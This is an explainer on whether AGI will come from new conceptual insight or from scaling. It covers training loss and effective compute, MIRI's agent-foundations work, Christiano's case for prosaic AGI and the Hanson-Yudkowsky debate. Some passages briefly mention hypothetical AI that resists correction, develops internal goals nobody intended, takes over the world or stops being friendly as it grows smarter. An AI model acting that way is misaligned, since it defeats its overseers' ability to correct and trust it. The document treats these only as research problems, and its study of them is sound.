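# Conceptual insight versus scaling as the expected source of AGI capability

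## What is being disputed when people set insight against scaling?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work, though authors set the threshold differently. Around 2018 nobody knew how to build one, and researchers disagreed about what was missing. Some thought AGI would take conceptual insight, meaning a new idea about how intelligence or learning works, which makes possible what more resources alone would not. Others put more weight on scaling, which means improving a model by using more computation, parameters and data with roughly the same method.

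The question has mattered a great deal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Researchers who expect AGI to be a larger version of an existing system can start testing the smaller version now, while those who expect it to rest on an undiscovered idea cannot experiment on it in advance and so have a reason to study intelligence in general terms.

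Few people expect AGI to come from insight alone or scaling alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, for example, lists computation, data and algorithmic efficiency as the key drivers of progress so far. The disagreement is about how fundamental the ideas still needed for AGI must be.

### Training a neural network

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of parameters or more, and nobody sets them by hand. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how training sets them. Developers start from random values, feed in a stretch of text, and have the network output probabilities for each next symbol. They then compute a number that measures how badly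 those probabilities fit the real text. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how a small change to each parameter would alter that number, and software slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that makes the real text more probable. Repeating this over enormous amounts of text is called gradient descent.

The loss measures the misfit. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, then averages the results. If a model gives "really" a probability of 5 percent, "like" 40 percent and "chocolate" 10 percent, the negative logarithms are 3.00, 0.92 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 2.07. If more training raises "chocolate" to 20 percent, the loss drops to 1.84. A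 lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because writers are not fully predictable.

Researchers also call this loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In the first case it is about 8, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Pretraining loss is a model's loss on unseen text right after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for such things as solving science problems and writing working code. Loss is therefore a good measure of the first stage but a poor measure of the whole process. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three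 years apart, differ little in pretraining loss, and attributes OpenAI's progress in between almost entirely to later stages of training and to models that reason before answering. Raschka still finds it striking how well pretraining loss tracks perceived performance.

Training computation is the total arithmetic that a training run uses. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The total rises with the size of the network and the amount of text, so "more computation" usually means more of both.

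The term "algorithm" covers everything else about the recipe, including the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the optimizer (the rule that turns the loss into parameter changes) and the training objective (what the loss or reward measures). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also includes the schedule that sets the size of each parameter change, and the way developers divide a budget between a bigger network and more text. By convention, the term covers data selection too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers the term "software progress", because better data may account for most of the gains that people credit to algorithms. In this wide sense, algorithmic progress is any change in method or data that achieves the same performance with less computation.

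The standard example of a large change is the move from the LSTM to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer links each token directly to the tokens before it, and during training it can do this for a whole passage at once.

### Effective compute

To compare a better recipe with a bigger budget, researchers convert one into the other. Effective compute is

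C_eff = A × C

where C is physical training computation and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some reference method. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define A as the inverse of the training computation that a given level of capability requires, so that halving the requirement doubles A. By their figures, reaching the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, became 700 times cheaper between 2019 and 2026. On that yardstick A went from 1 to 700.

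Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²² FLOP using the reference method, so that A is 1. For its next model, it uses 10 times the computation and a method 3 times as efficient. Effective compute rises 30-fold to 3 × 10²³, so the new model should perform about as well as one trained by the old method with 30 times the computation. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, the extra computation supplies about two thirds of the improvement and the better method one third.

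Such a split between scale and ideas doesn't settle the dispute, because A measures only how much computation a change saves, not what kind of change it was. A hundred tweaks that each raise efficiency by 7 percent would, if they simply multiplied, raise A about 870-fold, and one deep idea could do the same. That difference is central for somebody asking whether AGI needs a discovery, because a company can hire engineers to produce tweaks at a fairly steady rate but cannot schedule a discovery.

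The gains from individual tweaks do not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments, in which they changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computation it took to reach a fixed loss. Most changes made a difference of less than a factor of two. Together, the full set of improvements reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 relative to an LSTM, while multiplying the individual gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

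Another problem is that using a single value of A means assuming that an improvement saves the same factor of computation at every budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this assumption using a line that relates capability to the logarithm of training computation. Under the assumption, an innovation shifts the line without changing its slope. If the slope changes, the saving depends on the budget. In an invented example, two methods perform equally at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the newer one has a slope 20 percent steeper. At a budget of F, the newer method matches the older one run with (F/10¹⁶)^0.2 times as much computation. This gives it no advantage at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tenfold advantage at 10²¹ and a hundredfold advantage at 10²⁶, so someone who tested it only near 10¹⁶ FLOP would see little reason to adopt it.

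The transformer seems to be an improvement of this scale-dependent kind. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Their largest transformer had only about 29 million parameters, so the size of the advantage in frontier models is an extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier analysis, fitted statistical models to existing results and estimated that changes in slope were negligible. The direct comparison is better evidence about LSTMs and transformers specifically, because it holds the other ingredients fixed.

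Epoch AI gives a looser example from two later training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and reasoning training teaches a model to reason at length. Both would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but they became important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

There is no unique way to divide the credit for ideas like these between insight and scale. In the hypothetical example, the hundredfold advantage at 10²⁶ FLOP requires both the idea and someone to pay for that much compute. Epoch AI concludes that a measured A that rises every year can look like a steady flow of inventions when developers are running a few old ones at ever larger scale.

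A deeper problem with using the formula to settle the dispute is that effective compute does not distinguish between reaching an existing capability with less computation and reaching a new one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges this limitation. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can do the first without the second. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of the original's training computation, but it did not extend the frontier of capability. On the strongest version of the case for insight, the present method cannot reach some part of general intelligence with any amount of computation. The computation it needed would then be infinite, and A would be undefined. Effective compute assumes that the present method would eventually get there, which people who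 believe an idea is missing deny.

A loss curve alone provides little evidence of what caused an improvement. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI plotted the loss against dates, and Raschka wished for the same plot against training FLOP. Without that second plot, the acceleration could have come from bigger budgets, many small tweaks, better data or a new idea.

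### Three separate claims

Arguments about insight and scaling often run together three claims that need separate defences.

1. Building AGI needs fundamental ideas that nobody yet has.
2. Aligning AGI needs deeper understanding than building it does.
3. Alignment research should therefore put theory first, and study agency, optimization or learning in general before engineering safeguards for particular systems.

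The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the organisation most closely associated with the theory-first position. It tried for many years to clear up basic confusions about intelligence and alignment before AI became capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

MIRI published its first research agenda, called agent foundations, in 2014. The term now covers mathematical research on what it means to be an agent that reasons, decides and pursues goals inside the world it models. Such an agent is smaller than its surroundings, has no sharp boundary with them and must reason about itself. Standard theories of rational choice mostly assume these complications away.

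The purpose of the work was what MIRI calls deconfusion. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) explains this as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". It gives the example of infinity. Around 1700, able mathematicians struggled to understand how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity. Later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts and passed them on, so students today don't have the same confusion.

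People with this programme can still think AGI is possible without new theory. In the same document, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that humanity could probably "hill-climb its way to AGI" without coherent concepts of optimization, because evolution had produced human intelligence with no model of what it was doing. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet humans invented birth control, and Soares feared a similar mismatch in systems that developers produce by large amounts of gradient descent. So a person can accept the possibility of what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works, and worry more about the lack of understanding for that very reason. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, describes modern AI as mostly harnessing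 a simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, and calls that process less interpretable than designing something from scratch.

The reverse combination is also coherent. Someone might think that building AGI requires a discovery about how minds represent and pursue goals, but that aligning it requires no further insight, because whoever makes the discovery will also know how to set the goals.

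A need for deep understanding also doesn't mean that theory must come first. MIRI's own account of scientific history includes Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic phenomena through experiment and intuition before James Clerk Maxwell wrote the mathematics. A reader could agree that alignment requires a theory like Maxwell's and still conclude that the work to do now is experimental, like Faraday's, and should be done on trained networks. To conclude that theory should come first, one must also assume that theorists can make progress before they see the system, and that their results will apply to whatever developers end up building and arrive soon enough to be used.

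Someone can also believe that theory should come first without accepting either of the other claims. A funder who expects ordinary engineering to be enough for both building and aligning AGI might still pay for theory early, because mathematics is cheap and slow and few people are doing it. The belief that AGI needs an undiscovered idea is a reason to work on general theory, since there is no particular system to study yet, but also a reason to wait, since a theory written before the discovery may describe the wrong kind of system.

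## What did alignment researchers expect between 2016 and 2019?

People looking back on this period often say that agent-foundations researchers chose theory because they expected AGI to need conceptual breakthroughs. Versions of this explanation also circulated at the time. Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) was a forum post linking to MIRI's November 2018 announcement of new research directions. In a comment on the post, a reader called rk sketched a "MIRI-ish view" that intelligence possibly needs lots of fundamental insights and that safety needs lots of similar ones. rk contrasted this with Christiano's view that prosaic AGI is possible.

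MIRI's own documents support the half of this summary about safety much better than the half about intelligence.

### MIRI's forecasts in 2017

In April 2017, MIRI told supporters in *2017 Updates and Strategy* that its senior staff now thought AGI might arrive sooner than they had believed. Most of the reasons it gave concerned effort: AI research was attracting more money and talent, groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had made AGI their stated goal, and the field was showing clearer signs of profit. One reason concerned ideas and was based on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

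AlphaGo led MIRI to lower its estimate of how many significant conceptual breakthroughs AI would need to rival humans in other domains. Within a few months, the program had gone from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the best. MIRI's staff did not consider it a large conceptual advance, and they were surprised that known and fairly general algorithms, given a lot of computation, ran into so few obstacles in a game that people find very hard.

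This is the best evidence for the common summary, because MIRI's estimate of the number of breakthroughs needed could fall only if it started above zero. But MIRI gave no figure before or after AlphaGo, and its estimate was moving towards scaling a year before GPT-1 existed.

MIRI reported that its researchers had no consensus on when AGI would be developed. Their combined estimate put "medium-to-high probability" on scenarios in which nobody had developed AGI by 2035, although on average they considered AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. This forecast does not imply that they thought new ideas were needed, because someone who thought existing methods would be enough, but only on the computers of 2045, would have given the same answer.

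Shorter timelines led MIRI to give more weight in its plans to scenarios in which AGI resembles present-day machine learning. It had already added a second research agenda in 2016, on aligning advanced machine learning systems, and was hiring engineers to prototype safety ideas related to machine learning. Yet Soares expected little progress on this work in 2017. On a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), he predicted a 1 for both error tolerance and value specification, the two categories that held most of the machine learning agenda, and a 3 for decision theory. These scores reflected both how many hours MIRI planned to spend and how hard the problems looked. They suggest that MIRI still put much of its effort into work outside machine learning.

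### What MIRI thought was missing

By November 2018 MIRI was explaining its work mainly as deconfusion. Soares (2018) thought people were still too confused about alignment to state the problem precisely. He wanted future AGI developers to see the problem clearly, but did not expect answers to the theoretical questions to tell them directly how to build an aligned system.

Soares used infinity and electromagnetism to show why this kind of clarity is valuable. Maxwell needed three lines for what had filled hundreds of pages of Faraday's laboratory notes, and Soares concluded that a field starts to progress properly and quickly once someone has formalized its intuitions. He had seen something similar in discussions of AI risk. In 1998, he recalled, serious people still said things like "we could just unplug it", but by 2018 a teenager could avoid that confusion by reading Nick Bostrom's book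 *Superintelligence*.

He was modest about where alignment stood on this path. Most of MIRI's current research, he wrote, was at best like Faraday's journal.

Soares illustrated the gap with *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a 2018 essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky imagined a world in which humanity tries to land on the Moon before it understands Newtonian mechanics or calculus. Engineers there could build increasingly powerful rockets by trial and error, but they would have no sound way to work out where to point them, and more thrust would not help. The analogy implies that alignment needs a new conceptual insight, but leaves open whether capability needs one too.

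Game-playing programs provided a real example of missing concepts. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo reason about a board, which is a small, abstract world. Soares thought that, intuitively, nobody needs to fear that such a program will take over the world, even on an implausibly large computer, and that some alignment difficulties begin only when a system reasons about the real world. But he could not say what "reasoning about the real world" means. It cannot require an accurate physical theory, since ancient humans reasoned well enough without one. It might require an internal model that is a small representation of the whole of reality, but he asked why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits would then count as one when a chessboard does not.

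Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, two MIRI researchers, organised confusions of this kind in *Embedded Agency* (2018), an introduction to the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The same four headings structure MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018):

- Embedded world-models: how an agent can model a large physical environment when no sharp boundary separates the two. One difficulty is the ontological crisis, in which an agent replaces its picture of the world with a better one and its goal no longer refers to anything in the new picture.
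- Decision theory: how an agent can work out the consequences of choices it will not make. If it is a program that can inspect its own code, it may be able to prove what it will do, and it then becomes unclear what "if I did otherwise" means.
- Robust delegation: how to build a highly capable agent that people can trust to act for them. This includes corrigibility, which means that the agent accepts correction, and the question of how anyone can justify trust in a successor smarter than themselves.
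- Subsystem alignment: how to make sure that the parts of a system do not work at cross purposes, and above all that it does not create internal processes that pursue goals nobody intended.

An engineer may not have to solve any of these problems to build a capable system. Humans are embedded agents, and they evolved without anyone having a theory of embedded agency, which was the comparison that worried Soares. The list describes what people would need to understand to predict and direct an AGI.

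### Logical induction, a worked example

MIRI's favourite example of successful deconfusion was logical induction, a 2016 theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

Ordinary probability theory works well for dice but not for mathematics. It requires that when one statement logically implies another, the implied statement must be at least as probable. Since every theorem follows from the axioms, a reasoner who is certain of the axioms must immediately give every theorem a probability of 1, even one that would take a thousand years to prove. Mathematicians are often uncertain about conjectures, and this is rational because they have not had time to finish thinking. Before logical induction, there was no satisfactory account of how to reason well in that position.

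Logical induction treats probabilities as market prices. Each day, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical statement on a list. A contract on a statement pays 1 if the statement is proved and 0 if it is refuted, so a price of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of 30 percent. Hypothetical traders buy and sell at these prices, using any strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time (that is, reasonably fast). The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

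Statements of the form "the nth decimal digit of π is 7" are already true or false, but nobody can quickly check them for very large n. About a tenth of the known digits are sevens. Suppose this continues and no fast method predicts where the sevens fall. If a reasoner kept pricing contracts that pay 1 when such a statement is true at 0.2, a trader could keep selling them and make an average profit of about 0.1 on each, forever. The definition of a logical inductor rules that out, so its prices must settle near 0.1, the probability a sensible person would give.

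The theory is of no practical use for building AI because the known algorithm that satisfies the definition is far too slow. Soares agreed that machine learning researchers were not using it and said that they were not supposed to. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down a theory, even in principle, of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and now somebody could. He added that the result gives at least a hint about how real AI systems might reason, since they may also use probabilities in mathematics.

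Logical induction shows that theorists can make progress on a basic question about reasoning before they see the system they are worried about, but it is much weaker evidence that such progress helps with alignment. Soares acknowledged that outsiders had to judge MIRI's deconfusion "mostly via abstract arguments", with little support from concrete demonstrations. MIRI also found this kind of progress hard to forecast or sustain. It gave itself the top score of 5 in both 2015 and 2016 for the area that includes logical induction, but only a 2 in 2017. For Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can reason about one smarter than itself, it predicted a 1 in both 2016 and 2017 and recorded a 4 each time. For error tolerance, it predicted a 3 in 2015 and 2016 and recorded a 1.

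### The plan to replace gradient descent

Alongside agent foundations, MIRI had begun a more secretive programme based on ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. One aim was to find entirely new low-level foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent, that would be transparent and alignable from the start. Another was to identify parts of cognition that people could understand as cognition, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. The researchers built software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and reasoned about it with type theory, a branch of logic that classifies mathematical objects and programs.

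Soares said MIRI was looking for a new paradigm because he expected that an AGI built on principles similar to those of current systems would be too opaque to align in practice, even after major progress in making such systems robust. His argument did not assume that gradient descent could not produce AGI. The new methods did not have to beat machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment, and he warned that they were "not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon". But they did have to be broadly applicable, as gradient descent is.

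Charlie Steiner, commenting on Bensinger's post, wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like. He argued that a program that recognises cats has to be complicated because cats are complicated. He doubted that any choice of model would remove that complexity, though a better design might divide it into pieces small enough for people to understand. If Steiner was right, much of the opacity of neural networks comes from the tasks they perform, and new foundations would reduce it less than MIRI hoped. John Maxwell supported the goal of deconfusion but argued that MIRI was causing itself some confusion by using "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and for an agent's steering of its surroundings towards what it prefers. He noted that the algorithms for the two are often quite different.

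MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless there was a specific reason to publish them. Soares's explanation of this policy bears on the link between insight and AGI, because he had to consider what would happen if deconfusion succeeded. He described two possibilities, each with an analogy.

In one, a theory of alignment would be like interval arithmetic. A computer normally stores a rounded number without tracking the accumulated rounding error. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound instead, so the square root of "between 4 and 9" is "between 2 and 3". This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Such a theory would make AGI safer but no easier to build, and MIRI should publish it widely.

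In the other case, an alignment theory would be like probability theory. Probability theory cannot classify a picture by itself, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. An alignment theory of that kind might help people build AGI, so publishing it might do harm.

Soares did not know which analogy would prove right. He thought the second mattered less if timelines were short, because a new theory would have little time to change how people build AI if deep learning was already close to AGI. Many of his colleagues found short timelines at least plausible, but others disagreed. In a footnote, he suggested that descendants of gradient descent and deep learning might be the easiest route both to an AGI nobody can align and to one people can align. This implies that he was not convinced AGI needed an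 undiscovered idea.

### Christiano's case for working on prosaic AGI

Christiano made his argument about prosaic AGI in November 2016 and republished it in the same month as MIRI's 2018 update. He expected the developers of prosaic AGI to learn a great deal about architectures and training, but nothing that would transform the alignment problem.

Christiano put the chance of such a system at more than 10 percent. This low lower bound is compatible with thinking that AGI will probably need new ideas, so his stated view on this point need not have been far from MIRI's. His evidence was mostly historical. Over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well against approaches that required people to understand how to think. He knew of no convincing argument that this trend would stop short of AGI.

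More distinctively, he thought a 10 percent chance of prosaic AGI was enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research. He had several reasons, not all of which depend on the 10 percent figure.

Christiano argued that alignment researchers could begin at once. He could imagine writing code that might, with enough computation and adjustment, become a superhuman reinforcement learner, but nobody could write code for an alignment method that would keep it pursuing human values. Existing alignment proposals depended only weakly on the missing details of the system. He also gave a bound on how much not knowing those details could slow the research. If the most likely answer to an open design question has probability p, a researcher who bets on it does useful work with probability p, so knowing the correct answer in advance could speed up the research by a factor of at most 1/p. With four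 equally likely architectures, that factor is at most four. The bound is useful only if researchers can list the possibilities, and people who expected AGI to require an unknown idea thought they could not. Christiano avoided this difficulty by considering only prosaic AGI, which by definition requires no such idea.

The possibility that AGI might arrive early strengthened the case for working on prosaic AGI. If AGI came soon, it was much more likely to be prosaic, because there would have been less time to find a new idea. Few people would have worked on alignment by then either, so each hour of research would count for more. Christiano guessed that alignment work was perhaps 10 times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. In an extreme hypothetical case, prosaic AGI has a 10 percent chance and always comes early, while every other kind comes late. An hour spent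 on prosaic AGI then has an expected weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1, slightly more than the 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for an hour spent on everything else, even though prosaic AGI is less likely.

Christiano thought work on the prosaic case might be useful even if the forecast was wrong, because whatever people eventually built would probably use many of the same techniques and have some of the same problems.

He knew that some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. He replied that nobody should be confident of this, because showing that a problem has no solution means ruling out every possible solution, just as showing that a computer system is unbreakable means ruling out every possible attack. If alignment really was infeasible, he thought strong evidence of this would be extremely valuable, because developers would then have to coordinate to avoid building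 prosaic AGI and could not count on solving alignment afterwards.

This last argument is a stronger reason to study the problem than to think it can be solved. MIRI's researchers could accept it and still expect the research to show that the problem cannot be solved. The argument also weakens the case for waiting for a general theory of intelligence, since such a theory would not by itself show that a particular class of learning systems cannot be controlled.

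### A forecast that assumed breakthroughs

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group whose members came from MIRI and other organisations, published a forecasting model based on the explicit premise that AI progresses by accumulating insights. The group defined insights as fundamental advances in understanding that improve a system without increasing the resources spent on it. It assumed that more computing power could help, but would not be enough without new insights.

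The group first listed the major technical insights behind current AI and who discovered each. The list was broad, going back to China's Han dynasty according to *More Insight Timelines*, a proposal for similar lists in other fields. The group found that insights had appeared at a roughly constant rate since 1945. It then used a Pareto distribution to model the unknown total number of insights AGI would require. An interactive version let users enter their own guess at the share already discovered.

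A Pareto distribution has a long tail, which allows for the possibility that the total is far larger than anything found so far. If researchers have n insights and do not yet have AGI, the chance that AGI needs more than k times n is

P(N > kn) = k^(−a)

where N is the total and a sets how quickly the tail thins out. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that a is 1, that insights have come at a constant rate for the 73 years from 1945 to 2018, and that one ignores the older entries. Reaching k times the current stock then takes another 73 × (k − 1) years. The chance of having enough insights reaches 25 percent in 2042 and 50 percent in 2091, but it does not reach 90 percent until about 2675. If a is 2 instead, the 50 percent date moves forward to 2048.

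A model like this can show what follows from a belief about how much is left to discover, but not that the belief is true. The historical list does not include AGI, so it provides no direct evidence about the total number of insights AGI requires. The constant rate also depends on who compiles the list and when, because a change that looks minor in its own decade may look fundamental later. An old idea can also become more valuable at larger scale, as the transformer seems to have done, and a count of insights does not measure this.

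The Median Group was associated with the assumption that AGI needs breakthroughs, but it did not commit itself to that view. In the same year, after hearing a scenario for near-term AGI that its members found surprising, it published a rough estimate of whether someone could train an AGI by deep reinforcement learning. The answer depended on how much more difficult real life is than Go, which was very hard to estimate.

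### The disagreement in 2019

In August 2019 AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, interviewed Christiano about why he was more optimistic than others in the field. He described a dispute with MIRI that was almost entirely about how hard alignment would be. The interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, contains little argument about whether AGI will need new ideas.

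Christiano thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve alignment on paper in advance, so completely that no extra engineering effort would be necessary. He believed MIRI's researchers put this chance close to zero. They also disagreed about what to conclude from failed attempts. Christiano compared alignment to problems about algorithms. He said many of those are impossible and many of the others can be solved with a year of work, or with 10 or 100 years, but few clean problems are solvable and still unsolved after enormous effort. He gave factoring large numbers as an example of a problem people have worked on for a very long time. He therefore concluded little from a few failures. MIRI's researchers thought the failures pointed to a deep core difficulty, but Christiano was not convinced they had identified one.

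MIRI and Christiano also disagreed about the comparison with evolution. MIRI took it as a warning, while Christiano considered deliberate breeding. He said that people might well succeed if they tried to breed a friendly, docile animal modestly smarter than humans. As he understood it, MIRI replied that such an animal would not stay friendly if its intelligence or situation changed radically. He doubted that it had to, because it would only need to help people produce a slightly smarter friendly successor, and each generation would bring more intelligence to the problem. He admitted that the two sides had not got far with this argument. It depends on whether small errors shrink or accumulate across generations, and neither side had evidence about that from AI systems.

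The interviewers then asked Christiano what would change if he learned that AGI would not be prosaic. He said that aligning a different kind of algorithm was potentially "a different game", and that his own solution might be useless. But he expected the two problems to share many subproblems. He thought that even aligning expert systems, which rely on rules that people write down, would involve much of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn. He had no strong view about whether the news would make him expect AGI sooner or later. He also described prosaic AI as about the worst case for alignment, because it involves so much trial and error. MIRI agreed that prosaic AI was a bad case, but disagreed with him about whether to work within it or look for a way around it.

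His estimates sounded gloomy only by the standards of the wider field. He guessed that a failure to align AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, and he put the odds at two to one that a non-trivial problem existed at all, though he called all such numbers made up. He told AI Impacts that many machine learning researchers thought they would try things, run into some problems and probably solve them, and that very few agreed with MIRI's intuitions or understood where they came from. This is one participant's account, and MIRI's researchers might have described their side differently.

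### Which claims did each party hold?

MIRI was most confident that aligning AGI requires deeper understanding than building it. In 2017 it planned to explain why a deep understanding of how AI systems' cognition achieves objectives was likely to be critical for alignment, and in 2018 Soares argued that developers could reach AGI without that understanding. MIRI was less committed to the claim that building AGI requires new ideas. In 2017 its staff expected that some number of breakthroughs would be needed, but they disagreed about timelines, and MIRI never made its whole case for theory depend on the need for new ideas. It prioritized theory in its own work, supported by software experiments, and Soares recommended the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind to people who wanted to work on the problem in other ways.

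Christiano left open whether building AGI would require new conceptual insights, but he thought prosaic AGI, built without them, was likely enough to plan for. He agreed that alignment needed ideas nobody yet had, though he did not think these had to include a general theory of intelligence. Like MIRI, he did much of his research on paper, before the systems it concerned existed, but he wanted it to focus on systems that learn by searching for behaviour that scores well.

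The Median Group's insight model assumed the claim about building AGI and had no bearing on the other two claims. The machine learning researchers Christiano described did not think deeper understanding was needed, so they rejected the case for doing theory first. They were confident that trial and error would solve problems, but that did not commit them to a view on whether scaling would be enough to reach AGI.

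## Why might AGI need new ideas, and how did the bitter lesson answer?

A decade before MIRI's plans for 2017 and 2018, Yudkowsky argued that AGI would need new ideas, and the economist Robin Hanson disputed much of his reasoning. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a separate case for new ideas, based on what neural networks could not do. In March 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton published a short essay that people often cite as a reply to all such arguments, though it is a much better reply to some than to others.

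### Building what one does not understand

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Artificial Addition*, imagined a world where people add numbers by instinct, without knowing how. Experts there build calculators by typing in arithmetical facts one at a time. The machines work for numbers up to a hundred but give an error for 200 plus 200. The best experts expect to need at least a century to match a twelve-year-old. Others think they can get there faster by letting the machine read the web, evolving an adder, waiting for computers as powerful as the brain, copying a brain neuron by neuron, or training a neural network to add even if they don't understand how it does so.

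What these people lack is a short rule about digits and carrying. Whoever knows it can build a machine that adds numbers of any size. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were in the same position with intelligence, and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. General intelligence depends on basic principles that people could grasp but have not yet discovered.
2. Very few possible designs are intelligent, so someone who does not know the principles has almost no chance of finding one.
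3. Collecting facts, imitating nature and adding computing power are ways to avoid looking for the principles.
4. Researchers must therefore discover the principles before they can build general intelligence.

His historical precedent was a problem about burglar alarms. If an alarm goes off, there was probably a burglar, but if one then hears of a small earthquake nearby, there probably was not. Ordinary logic handles this badly because a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows. Researchers invented dozens of special logics to handle such cases, but Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks made them unnecessary. These networks are diagrams of what influences what, with probabilities attached.

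Suppose, with invented numbers, that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on 1 percent of days, independently, and that the alarm sounds whenever either happens and at no other time. Hearing the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 1 percent to about 50 percent. Learning that an earthquake happened lowers it back to 1 percent, without anyone having to write a special rule about earthquakes, because the earthquake already explains the alarm.

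The obvious objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of it. In the essay, he attributed this idea to one of the people he mocked, and near the end he wrote, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." A year later, in a December 2008 post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he conceded that evolving an AI or duplicating a human brain would eventually work with enough resources. Evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon, or a simulation of a quintillion planets. He still claimed that understanding makes the job far easier.

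That turns the dispute into one about how much computation is needed, and gradient descent needs much less than evolution. Yudkowsky had compared building AI without insight to shooting blindfolded at a distant target. Training by backpropagation is more like learning after each shot which way to move the gun, so a shooter could hit the target without understanding ballistics. The method does require a score that improves as the system gets closer to what its builders want. Text prediction provides such a score for language, and how far that score leads towards general intelligence is a large part of the present dispute. Still, developers now train very capable language models without knowing in detail how they work, which is better evidence against Yudkowsky's conclusion than the example of evolution was.

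Yudkowsky also wanted understanding for a reason that this evidence does not affect. In the same 2008 post, he wrote that even if people could build an AI they did not understand, they could not predict that anything good would come of it. A few days later he described the default outcome of rapid self-improvement as an unfriendly AI "built by researchers with shallow insights". So he already thought people might reach dangerous AI without deep understanding, ten years before MIRI used evolution to make a similar point.

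### A few deep insights or a mass of content

Hanson questioned whether intelligence has a compact secret. He commented that some systems are just a mass of details, and that mastering them requires mastering those details.

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Much of their disagreement was about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson used "architecture" for the most important and least modular features of a system, and "content" for its small, modular features, including facts and anything else that helps the system direct its attention well. If a few changes of architecture supply most of the power, one team that finds them could leave everyone else behind, but if content supplies it, progress depends on many developers who build up content over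 time and probably share it.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and similar in design, yet only humans have built a technological civilisation. Four chimpanzees together cannot do what one human does. He concluded that modest changes to a brain can bring enormous gains in ability. He also thought evolution produces poor designs, so people should be able to find many ways to improve the human mind.

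Hanson agreed that improvements probably exist, but replied that this doesn't show how much architecture contributes compared with content, or how quickly anyone could find the improvements. A person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Yudkowsky later recalled that Hanson also explained the human lead over chimpanzees as a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate knowledge through culture.

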